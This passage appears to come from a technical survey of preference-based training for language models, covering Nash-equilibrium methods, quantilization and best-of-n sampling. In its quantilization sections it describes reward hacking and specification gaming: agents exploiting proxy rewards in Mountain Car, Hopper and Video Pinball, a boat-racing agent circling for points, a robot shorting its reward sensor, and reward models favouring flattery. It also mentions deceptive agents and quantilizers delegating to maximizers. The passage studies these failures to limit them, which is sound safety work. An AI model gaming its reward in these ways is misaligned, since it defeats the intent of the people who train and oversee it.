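The theorem also casts doubt on one of the experiments in the IPO paper. Azar and colleagues tested both methods on four responses with partly cyclic preferences. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, which beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time, while DPO favoured the first. They attributed DPO's choice to a single comparison that the first response won 99 per cent of the time. But the fourth response has the highest average win rate, so with evenly sampled pairs the exact minimum of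 the DPO loss ranks it first too. The difference probably came from the sampling or from training that had not converged.

### Should A or B win?

The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. A developer who replaced A with B would be overruling the 51 per cent of people who prefer A to B. A also wins whether or not the options include C, which nobody ranks first.

Switching from A to B moves 51 per cent of people from their first choice to their second, and 49 per cent from their last choice to their first. If each step in the ranking matters equally, B is clearly better. But the rankings don't show how much each step matters, and A's supporters might find B nearly as good as A or barely tolerable.

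Voting theorists have long debated the same choice between the Condorcet winner (A) and the Borda winner (B). The mathematics shows which answer each training method will favour, but choosing a method means deciding how the model should treat people who disagree with the majority. A third option is not to pool everyone's labels. Liu and colleagues describe EM-DPO, which infers distinct types of annotator and learns a policy for each. Their MinMax-DPO builds on it to choose the policy whose worst-off group loses least.

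### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues define the goal as a policy that no other policy beats. They set up a game in which one player picks a policy π, another picks π′, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers their policy's response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Because the game is symmetric, a policy that both players choose in equilibrium wins at least half the time against any other policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such a policy the von Neumann winner.

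In the three-summary cycle, the equilibrium gives X, Y and Z a third of the probability each. Munos and colleagues present this kind of result as a closer match to the diversity of human preferences. In a similar example with three groups, a tiny change in group sizes makes the Bradley-Terry optimum jump from one response to another, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly. But an equilibrium mixes responses only if there is a cycle. With the 51 and 49 per cent groups, the equilibrium always chooses A, so almost half of the population gets its least favourite answer every time.

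The KL penalty softens this. In the regularized game, each player also pays β times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy. Against a fixed opponent, a player then faces the KL-regularized objective with its win rate as the reward, and the exact solution gives its best reply. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y preferred to π*)/β) / Z,

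where P(y preferred to π*) is the average win rate of y against responses from π* itself. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies this. It is the IPO solution with the fixed data policy μ replaced by the trained policy. The table compares the two for the divided population when π_ref and μ are both uniform over A, B and C.

| β | IPO (A, B, C) | Regularized equilibrium (A, B, C) |
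|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.80, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.04, 0.96, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |

B leads under IPO because the opponent keeps producing C a third of the time. In the game, the opponent learns to avoid C, so only the comparison between A and B remains. The margin between them is so small that the penalty keeps both answers in use until β is well below 0.01.

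IPO finds the same equilibrium if the developer keeps sampling both responses in each pair from the current policy, so that μ changes with it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops this into a method called online IPO.

### How Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium

Players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. For many standard algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing every past version of a language model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent) so that the latest policy converges.

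At each step, Nash-MD builds an opponent by taking a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which averages their log probabilities. The algorithm then multiplies the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × the response's win rate against the opponent) and renormalises, where η is the step size. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that penalising KL divergence from two policies at once is the same as penalising divergence from their geometric mixture.

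After T steps, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 80,000 steps, and each step needs exact win rates for every possible response. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the guarantee is of little use for a language model trained for a few thousand noisy steps.

The practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent, asks the preference model which is better, and adjusts the policy in the direction

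∇ log π(y|x) × (P(y preferred to y′) − ½ − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))).

Subtracting ½ reduces noise without the critic that PPO needs. The opponent requires more computation, since each prompt needs a second response, and both the policy and the reference network must run for every token of that response. Mixing token by token gives a slightly different distribution from mixing whole responses, and Munos and colleagues left the analysis of that difference to future work.

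### The summarisation experiment

The experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. The mixture weight sets the policy's opponent, which is the policy itself at 0 and the fine-tuned starting model at 1.

| Weight on the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
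| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The best setting beat RLHF, but the dip at 0.25 suggests that noise accounts for several points. The clearest finding is that training against a fixed opponent worked badly. The resulting policy beat the starting model 94 per cent of the time but lost to the RLHF model 85 per cent of the time. Once a policy nearly always beats its opponent, its win rate has little room to rise, so the training signal fades. IPO also uses a fixed opponent, so it may have the same problem when its data come from a weak model.

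Munos and colleagues say that the experiment illustrates the method and does not show that it is better. The RLHF model used a reward model and the others used a preference model, so a difference in quality between the two could explain the gap. The team also did not tune each method's settings. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless cites the 59.8 per cent as the experimental result for Nash learning. It gives the method's drawback as the need to solve a min-max problem, where RLHF needs only a minimisation.

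### Successors on newer models

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) replaces reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of training on a contrastive loss. In the theoretical version, each round computes every response's win rate against the current policy and fits a new policy to those win rates. The average of the policies then approaches the Nash equilibrium. In the practical version (DNO), the current policy writes several responses per prompt, and a language model rates them along with a response from a stronger "teacher" model. DNO keeps pairs whose ratings differ widely and trains on them with the DPO loss.

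In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented DNO and used it to train two open models, with GPT-4o as both teacher and annotator. They measured win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, and corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Three rounds of training raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent and that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. The trained Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. With open models as annotators, the gains were 62 per cent as large for Llama and 82 per cent as large for Mistral.

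These are large gains, but they are weak evidence for the game theory. Each response gets a single numerical rating, so the pairs from one round cannot contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also say the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to the practical procedure. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the logistic target would be at most 0.73. DNO rescales the win rates and keeps only clear winners so that it can treat the target as 1. That brings back the unanimous labels that IPO was designed to handle. Each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, so the penalty does not hold the model near its starting point.

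The ablations (runs with one component removed) suggest that the gains come from the data. Removing the teacher's responses, dropping pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of fresh responses per prompt from 1 to 7 changed it by at most 2.1 points, so most of the sampling compute seems avoidable. The teacher still has to answer every one of the nearly 64,000 prompts, though.

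Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was also the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite work showing that judges favour models trained on data from the same source. They mention that SimPO, an offline method without a game, brought a similar Llama model to 44.7 per cent on the benchmark's standard version, with a different judge and reference. Their own online DPO runs, which they tuned little, ended below the starting model, so they drew no conclusion about whether DNO beats online DPO.

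Simple iterative methods may not try enough different responses, which resembles the exploration problem of online DPO. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, found that these methods therefore lack the theoretical guarantees of slower ones that estimate a preference model explicitly. Their method, ENPO, trains a second policy to explore and adds a term similar to supervised fine-tuning. This removes an exponential factor from the bound on how much the policy loses while learning. They report consistent gains over the RLHF and Nash baselines they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

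## Quantilization: capping how much more likely any action can become

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Making a response 10,000 times as likely therefore adds at most 9.2β to the penalty, and a larger error in the reward can outweigh that. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the density ratio itself. Her agent, called a quantilizer, never makes any action more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a trusted distribution.

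MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, contrasts the quantilizer with an expected utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. Taylor was concerned that a score rarely covers everything people care about. For example, a maximizer told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash. She was writing about powerful AI agents, but her definitions also apply to language models if we treat a whole response as the action, the proxy reward as the utility function, and the reference policy as the trusted or "base" distribution.

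### Sampling from the top fraction

To build a quantilizer, choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank all the responses by proxy reward and, starting from the top, keep them until they account for a share q of the reference policy's probability. Then sample from the kept responses in proportion to their reference probabilities:

- a response above the cut-off gets probability π_ref(y)/q
- the response at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left
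- a response below the cut-off gets zero.

In the three-response example, C and B have the highest rewards and together make up 40 per cent of the reference policy's output. With q = 0.4, C therefore gets 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and B gets 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With q = 0.2, C and B each get 0.5. With q = 0.1 the quantilizer always outputs C, and with q = 1 it matches the reference policy.

When several responses tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. Other definitions order the tied responses arbitrarily. The choice does not affect the results below.

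A quantilizer depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so doubling every reward changes nothing, unlike under the KL-regularized objective. A developer also doesn't need to compute a partition function. They can closely approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 100 responses from the reference policy and picking one at random from the ten that score highest.

### The cap and the bound on hidden costs

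The quantilizer's density ratio is at most 1/q. It equals 1/q above the cut-off and zero below it. The response y at the cut-off gets the leftover probability, which is at most π_ref(y)/q because the responses down to and including y have a total reference probability of at least q. Summing over any set of responses gives the same bound for the set, so if the reference policy produces some kind of response with probability p, the quantilizer produces it with probability at most p/q.

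A bound on harm follows in one line. Let c(y) be a hidden cost, the amount by which a response's true reward falls short of its proxy reward, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × (average cost under the reference policy).

The developer does not need to know which responses are costly. According to MIRI, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

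The table compares the quantilizer with two optima of the KL-regularized objective. The second, at β = 0.55, has the same KL divergence from the reference policy as the quantilizer (0.92).

| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
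| KL optimum, β = 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 6.1 |

At equal divergence, the KL optimum necessarily has a higher proxy reward, which it achieves by making C six times as likely. Whether this is better depends on where the reward model is wrong. The next table gives the average true reward when the reward model has overrated one response, whose true reward is −1.

| Policy | C is really worth −1 | B is really worth −1 |
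|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.55 | −0.31 | 0.92 |

The quantilizer does best when the rare response, C, is overrated. The hidden cost then rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the gain in proxy reward is larger than this increase. The quantilizer does worst when B, a common response, is overrated. The hidden cost then rises from 0.6 to 1.5, which is more than the gain in proxy reward. In both cases the hidden cost is exactly 2.5 times its level under the reference policy, so the bound cannot be tightened.

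### A mistaken reward on a rare response

The difference between the two limits is largest for very rare responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 and everything else 0.

At β = 1, the KL optimum multiplies the harmful response's weight by exp(20), about 485 million. Its weight becomes roughly 48,500, against a total of 1 for all other responses, so its probability is more than 99.99 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent.

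Always giving the harmful response means a KL divergence of 9.2, but the mistaken reward of 20 outweighs this penalty. In general, a response with reference probability p dominates the policy once its mistaken advantage exceeds about β log(1/p). Raising β to 5 would reduce the harmful response's share to about 0.5 per cent, but it would also make the policy less sensitive to correct rewards, and a mistaken score of 200 would make the harmful response dominate again. Under the quantilizer, its share stays at 0.1 per cent however large the error is. How often reward models make such large errors depends on how heavy the tail of their error distribution is, which matters for the chi-squared penalty in a later section.

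Both figures describe exact solutions. A real training run may never sample a response that appears once in 10,000 draws, in which case the model will not learn to exploit the error.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a worst-case sense. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) presents and extends her theorems. Suppose the developer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the reference policy. An adversary may place the cost on any response, subject to that limit.

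For a given k, a policy's worst-case average cost depends only on its largest density ratio, t. The adversary can put the entire cost on the response y with that ratio, setting it to k/π_ref(y). The average cost is then k under the reference policy and tk under the policy. If the policy gives any probability to a response the reference policy never produces, its average cost has no limit.

For a fixed cap t, the policy that earns the most proxy reward is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. It raises the probability of the highest-scoring response to the cap, then does the same for the next, and stops when the probabilities add up to one. The KL optimum at β = 1 in the table has a largest ratio of 3.43. A quantilizer with q = 0.29 has the same worst-case harm but an average proxy reward of 1.34 instead of 1.06.

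The usual argument for treating reward errors as if an adversary had chosen them, even though none did, is that optimization selects for high scores and errors produce high scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes this point with an analogy to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on random lists but slow on certain others. Shuffling the list first protects against the slow cases, but is pointless if the lists are already random. Likewise, sampling at random from good options helps only if errors tend to fall on the options the agent prefers, which Everitt and colleagues think they often do.

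Quantilizing does not always beat plain imitation of the reference policy, despite the optimality result. Imitation guarantees an average true reward of at least E[r] − k, and the quantilizer guarantees at least E[r] − k/q, where E[r] is the average proxy reward under each policy's own distribution. The quantilizer's guarantee is higher only when its gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy exceeds k(1/q − 1). In the example with q = 0.4 the gain is 0.75, so k must be below 0.5. This is why the quantilizer beat the reference policy when C was overrated (k = 0.3) but not when B was (k = 0.6).

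### When the missing part of the reward can be positive

Carey divides the true reward into an explicit part, which the designer writes down, and an implicit part, which the designer leaves out. Taylor assumes that the implicit part is never positive. Carey considers other assumptions but still requires the demonstrations to be adequate, meaning that the implicit reward averages at least −k under them. The reasoning is that a teacher who forgets to mention a rule will usually still follow it.

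If the implicit reward can be positive but has an upper limit b, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but that guarantee drops by b(1/q − 1), which is 9 when q = 0.1 and b = 1. It drops because the demonstrator might have been doing something valuable that nobody wrote down, and a quantilizer may stop doing it.

If the implicit reward has a lower limit of −b and no upper limit, either imitation or maximization gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 can do no better. The maximizer can lose at most b, so it is guaranteed the highest explicit reward minus b. The imitator is guaranteed its average explicit reward minus k.

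If the implicit reward is unbounded in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. In the three-response example, suppose A has an implicit reward of M/0.6 and C has one of −M/0.1, where M is large. These average to zero under the reference policy, so the demonstrations are adequate for any k. But the quantilizer with q = 0.4 drops A and makes C more common, so its average implicit reward is −2.5M. The same construction can make the average implicit reward arbitrarily negative for any policy that differs from the reference policy.

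This limits where the theorem applies. In a narrow task, it may be reasonable to assume that an unstated consideration can only make things worse, but when an agent acts freely in the world, ordinary actions can have large unforeseen consequences, good or bad. MIRI's announcement describes a related weakness, that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

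### Three games with misleading scores

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differs from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car must get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot must travel forward without falling over, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring indefinitely.

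The demonstrations were 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, using values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

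The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward in each game.

The results against imitation were much weaker. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" holds only for the maximizing baseline.

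The theorem applies only to Video Pinball, the only task where the implicit reward is never positive. In the other two tasks, a demonstration can be better than its proxy reward indicates. So the method did best on a task where it had no guarantee, and did worse than imitation on Video Pinball, where it had one. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better worst case but not a better result in any particular case. The method probably worked on Hopper because the attempts that leaned furthest forward were also among the best, as Carey's plots of the demonstrations showed.

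The networks also only approximate a quantilizer. Carey points out that they learn from a sample of the demonstrations rather than the underlying distribution, and imitate that sample imperfectly. The problem gets worse as q falls, since the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is only about four games. The experiments are suggestive at best, because they used small networks and five training runs per setting.

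### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues studied the same idea for agents that move between states and receive a reward in each. In some states the observed reward is corrupt. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

They first show that no agent can guarantee good performance without assumptions about how rewards can be corrupted. If any reward could be corrupt in any way, a robot that avoids the shower might be avoiding the one place where its sensor works. In the worst case, every agent has at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows the true reward.

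So they assume that at most a share ε of states is corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1, and stays there. At least a share 1 − δ of all states clears the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − δ). The average true reward is therefore at least

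δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)),

which is largest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can lose nearly all of it.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row gives the calculated reward for an agent that picks one of the high-scoring tiles at random and stays on it.

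| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (maximizes observed reward) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Random choice among high-scoring tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

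With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents roughly match the performance expected from random choice. With one goal tile they do worse than expected, and they do worst at δ = 0.8, the value the theorem recommends for this grid. The theorem assumes that good states are plentiful, but most tiles on this grid are worth only 0.1. Results also vary widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

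Softmax Q-learning chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, which is the reward-tilted distribution with a reference policy that treats all actions equally. Everitt and colleagues give an example where it fails badly. One action leads to a good state, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. The softmax agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while their quantilizing agent picks each state half the time.

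The advantage in this example comes from the choice of reference distribution, not from the cap. The agent in this example samples evenly from states, while softmax samples from actions. A quantilizer that ranked actions and kept the top fraction would also end up in the corrupt state most of the time, because most actions lead there. Similarly, in text generation, if the reward model overrates flattery and most of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, capping how much more likely each response can become does little to prevent flattery.

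Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where the agent cannot stay in one place, but say it is impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every possible policy.

### The reference policy must already be safe

The bound is a multiple of the reference policy's risk. If 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses are dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce only dangerous ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes quantilization as appealing because it lets a designer trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. But it also raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

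Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the reference policy. A language model's reference policy only approximates human behaviour, and nobody has measured how often that policy produces rare harmful responses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) raises the further concern that selecting for success means sampling from the actions of very capable agents, a riskier class, and makes it more likely that the sample includes a deceptive agent's actions.

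A developer also has to choose q without knowing how rare the dangerous responses are. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, each with a probability of 0.49, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack with a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack scores highest by a small margin, even though the scores correlate positively with acceptability under the reference policy. Quantilizing this model at different values of q gives the following averages.

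| q | Probability of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 or less | 1 | 0.40 |

A moderate q removes mediocre outputs and barely increases the probability of the hack. Once q is as small as the hack's probability under the base distribution, the quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer.

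### Repeated choices

The cap applies to each decision separately. An agent that quantilizes ten times in a row with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of ten actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Some harms require a sequence of actions, each of which may be harmless by itself. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

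This rules out quantilizing a language model token by token. At q = 0.5, a 300-token response could become about 10⁹⁰ times as likely. Keeping the overall cap at 2 over just ten steps would require q = 0.933 at each step, which discards only the bottom 7 per cent of options.

The alternative is to treat the whole response, or the agent's whole plan, as a single action and quantilize once. That restores the cap, but the developer then has to generate and rank complete responses or plans. It also remains unclear what should count as one action. If a company quantilizes each of a million conversations separately, the cap applies to each one but not to harm that depends on many conversations together.

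### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Another criticism is that a quantilizer is nearly the same as a perfect maximizer whose output is very short. If a maximizer picks the best strategy from a numbered list of 1/q strategies drawn at random from the reference distribution, it can report its choice in only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 bits at q = 0.001. The chosen strategy will typically be somewhere around the top fraction q. Critics argue that if restricting a superintelligent system to a few bits of output does not make it safe, quantilizing does not either.

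The converse needs a further assumption. A maximizer that can send ten bits does no better than a quantilizer only if the reference distribution gives each strategy with a ten-bit description a probability of around one in a thousand. That is plausible for a distribution over computer programs that favours short ones, where one of those programs could start a powerful optimizer, but much less plausible for the answers people give to questions. The equivalence shows that quantilization depends heavily on the reference distribution and that small values of q amount to a lot of optimization, but because it needs this assumption, it does not refute quantilization.

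### Agents that build other agents

Satisficing is the older idea of accepting any action whose expected score clears a threshold. A familiar objection is that a satisficer might clear the threshold by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI argues that quantilizers would rarely do this, because delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under a distribution of human actions and the cap limits how much more likely it can become.

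The reply holds as long as people rarely build maximizers. But writing a program that maximizes a score is ordinary work for a software engineer. If the probability of building a maximizer is 5 per cent under the reference distribution, it may be as high as 50 per cent for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. *Embedded Agency* adds that quantilization does not seem likely to "tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

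### Other ways to limit optimization

Everitt's threshold is a variation that keeps every option above a certain score instead of a fixed share of the probability. Its protection depends on many good options scoring above the threshold. Everitt and colleagues argue that this would be true of a boat-racing game in which a trained agent learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much score could choose among a wide range of winning strategies.

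A designer could also discard the top of the ranking, reasoning that a response that scores far above all others is probably a mistake. In the example with the hack, dropping the top 2 per cent removes it. Under Taylor's assumptions this is never worthwhile, because the hidden cost may fall on any response, regardless of its score. It makes sense only if the designer believes that errors become more common as scores rise, which many people suspect is true of reward models.

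Taylor's own extension, "targeted-impact" quantilization, requires the agent to have a low impact only in a specified domain, so it can get more of the benefits of maximization. *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, lists later work on "soft optimization" (2023) and "aspiration-based" designs (2024), which both aim to get an agent to do enough without overdoing it.

### Language models

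Quantilizing a language model is simple in principle, because the model can already sample from its own reference policy, but it requires many samples. A single answer at q = 0.01 takes about 100 samples and gives 6.6 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of samples. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing a generative model gains few bits for a lot of compute, and would probably work less well than using a bigger model trained for longer.

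Developers could do the extra sampling only once, by generating many responses, keeping the top fraction and fine-tuning a model to imitate them, much as Carey did with recorded games. The trained model would only approximate the quantilizer, and nothing would enforce the cap on responses outside the training sample. Best-of-n, a widely used related method, also caps each response's density ratio, at n.

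It is unclear whether any developer has trained a current language model as a strict quantilizer. *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

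## Best-of-n sampling and training a model to copy it

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with models that summarise Reddit posts. They drew n responses from the reference policy, scored them with the reward model and returned the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and in several later comparisons it achieved higher reward than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The distribution of its outputs has a simple formula, which researchers later used to train models to imitate best-of-n with a single draw.

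### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the chance that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores lower than y, and suppose no two responses have the same score. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score y or lower, but not all of them score lower. The draws are independent, so

π_n(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))^n − F(y)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. When every single response is rare, as in most open-ended text, the difference is close to n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y), which gives the density ratio

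π_n(y)/π_ref(y) ≈ n F(y)^(n−1).

The ratio never exceeds n, whether or not responses are rare, and it approaches n for the highest-scoring responses. A median response has F = ½, so best-of-16 makes it about 2,000 times less likely. In the three-response example, where each response is common, the exact formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34 at n = 4, which makes C 3.4 times as likely as in a single sample.

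The KL divergence follows from the ratio. It is the average of log n + (n − 1) log F over the responses that best-of-n returns. For draws from the reference policy F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the winner of n draws log F averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling beats a single draw from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), as scored by the same reward model that picked the winner. The n candidates and the single draw are n + 1 independent samples from the same policy, so the single draw scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1).

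The table compares best-of-n with a quantilizer that has the same cap (q = 1/n). The fourth column gives the highest win rate any policy can reach with the same divergence as best-of-n.

| n | KL of best-of-n | Win rate of best-of-n | Best possible win rate at that KL | KL of quantilizer | Win rate of quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.39 | 87.5% |
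| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 4.16 | 99.2% |

At n = 16, best-of-n and the quantilizer can each make a response at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The quantilizer takes all its answers from the top sixteenth of the ranking, while best-of-16 takes 64 per cent of its answers from there, so best-of-16 stays closer to the reference policy but wins less often. Best-of-42 has almost the same KL divergence from the reference policy as that quantilizer (2.76 nats) and wins 97.7 per cent of the time, but it can make a response up to 42 times as likely. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice for a developer worried about rare, harmful responses, while best-of-n is better for preserving the reference policy's general behaviour, as measured by KL divergence.

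Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be far too high when a few responses dominate. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They found the same problem in Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was loose even when n was about 20. When no response has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for most long answers. Best-of-n had therefore done at least as well as the earlier trade-off curves showed.

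### Why it is close to optimal

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. They chose win rate because comparisons show only which response is better, not by how much. A policy's win rate is the average of F over its responses, so the problem is the KL-regularized objective with F as the reward. Its solution is π_ref exp(cF), renormalized, where a larger c allows more drift from π_ref. Identity preference optimization aims for the same policy when its data come from the reference policy and the labels follow the ranking.

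Best-of-n has nearly the same form, since F^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) log F). It is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for the reward log F, with β = 1/(n − 1). For large n, nearly all the probability is near the top of the ranking, where log F is almost equal to F − 1, so the two policies almost coincide. Gui and colleagues find that the gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is still below one percentage point.

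Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get close to the same optimum by drawing n at random. Their method, best-of-Poisson, sets n to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. For a given average F, its divergence exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007 nats, compared with about 0.02 for best-of-2.

Yang proves a related result for long responses, under simplifying assumptions about the language model. If responses have m tokens and the KL budget is δ nats per token, best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) converges to the optimum of the constrained problem as m grows. For 500-token responses and a budget of 0.01 nats per token, n is about 148 samples per answer.

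Best-of-n is near-optimal for win rate, but this does not mean it uses compute efficiently. Sampling until a response scores in the top sixteenth takes 16 draws on average and gives a win rate of 96.9 per cent, the same as the quantilizer's. Beirami and colleagues therefore consider this method more effective than best-of-n for raising reward on a fixed compute budget.

### Imitating winners and losers

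Best-of-n multiplies the computation needed for every answer by n. A developer can avoid this by training the model to imitate the winning responses. With unlimited data, minimising the imitation loss would produce the best-of-n policy, but Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference policy, partly because the method discards every response except the winner.

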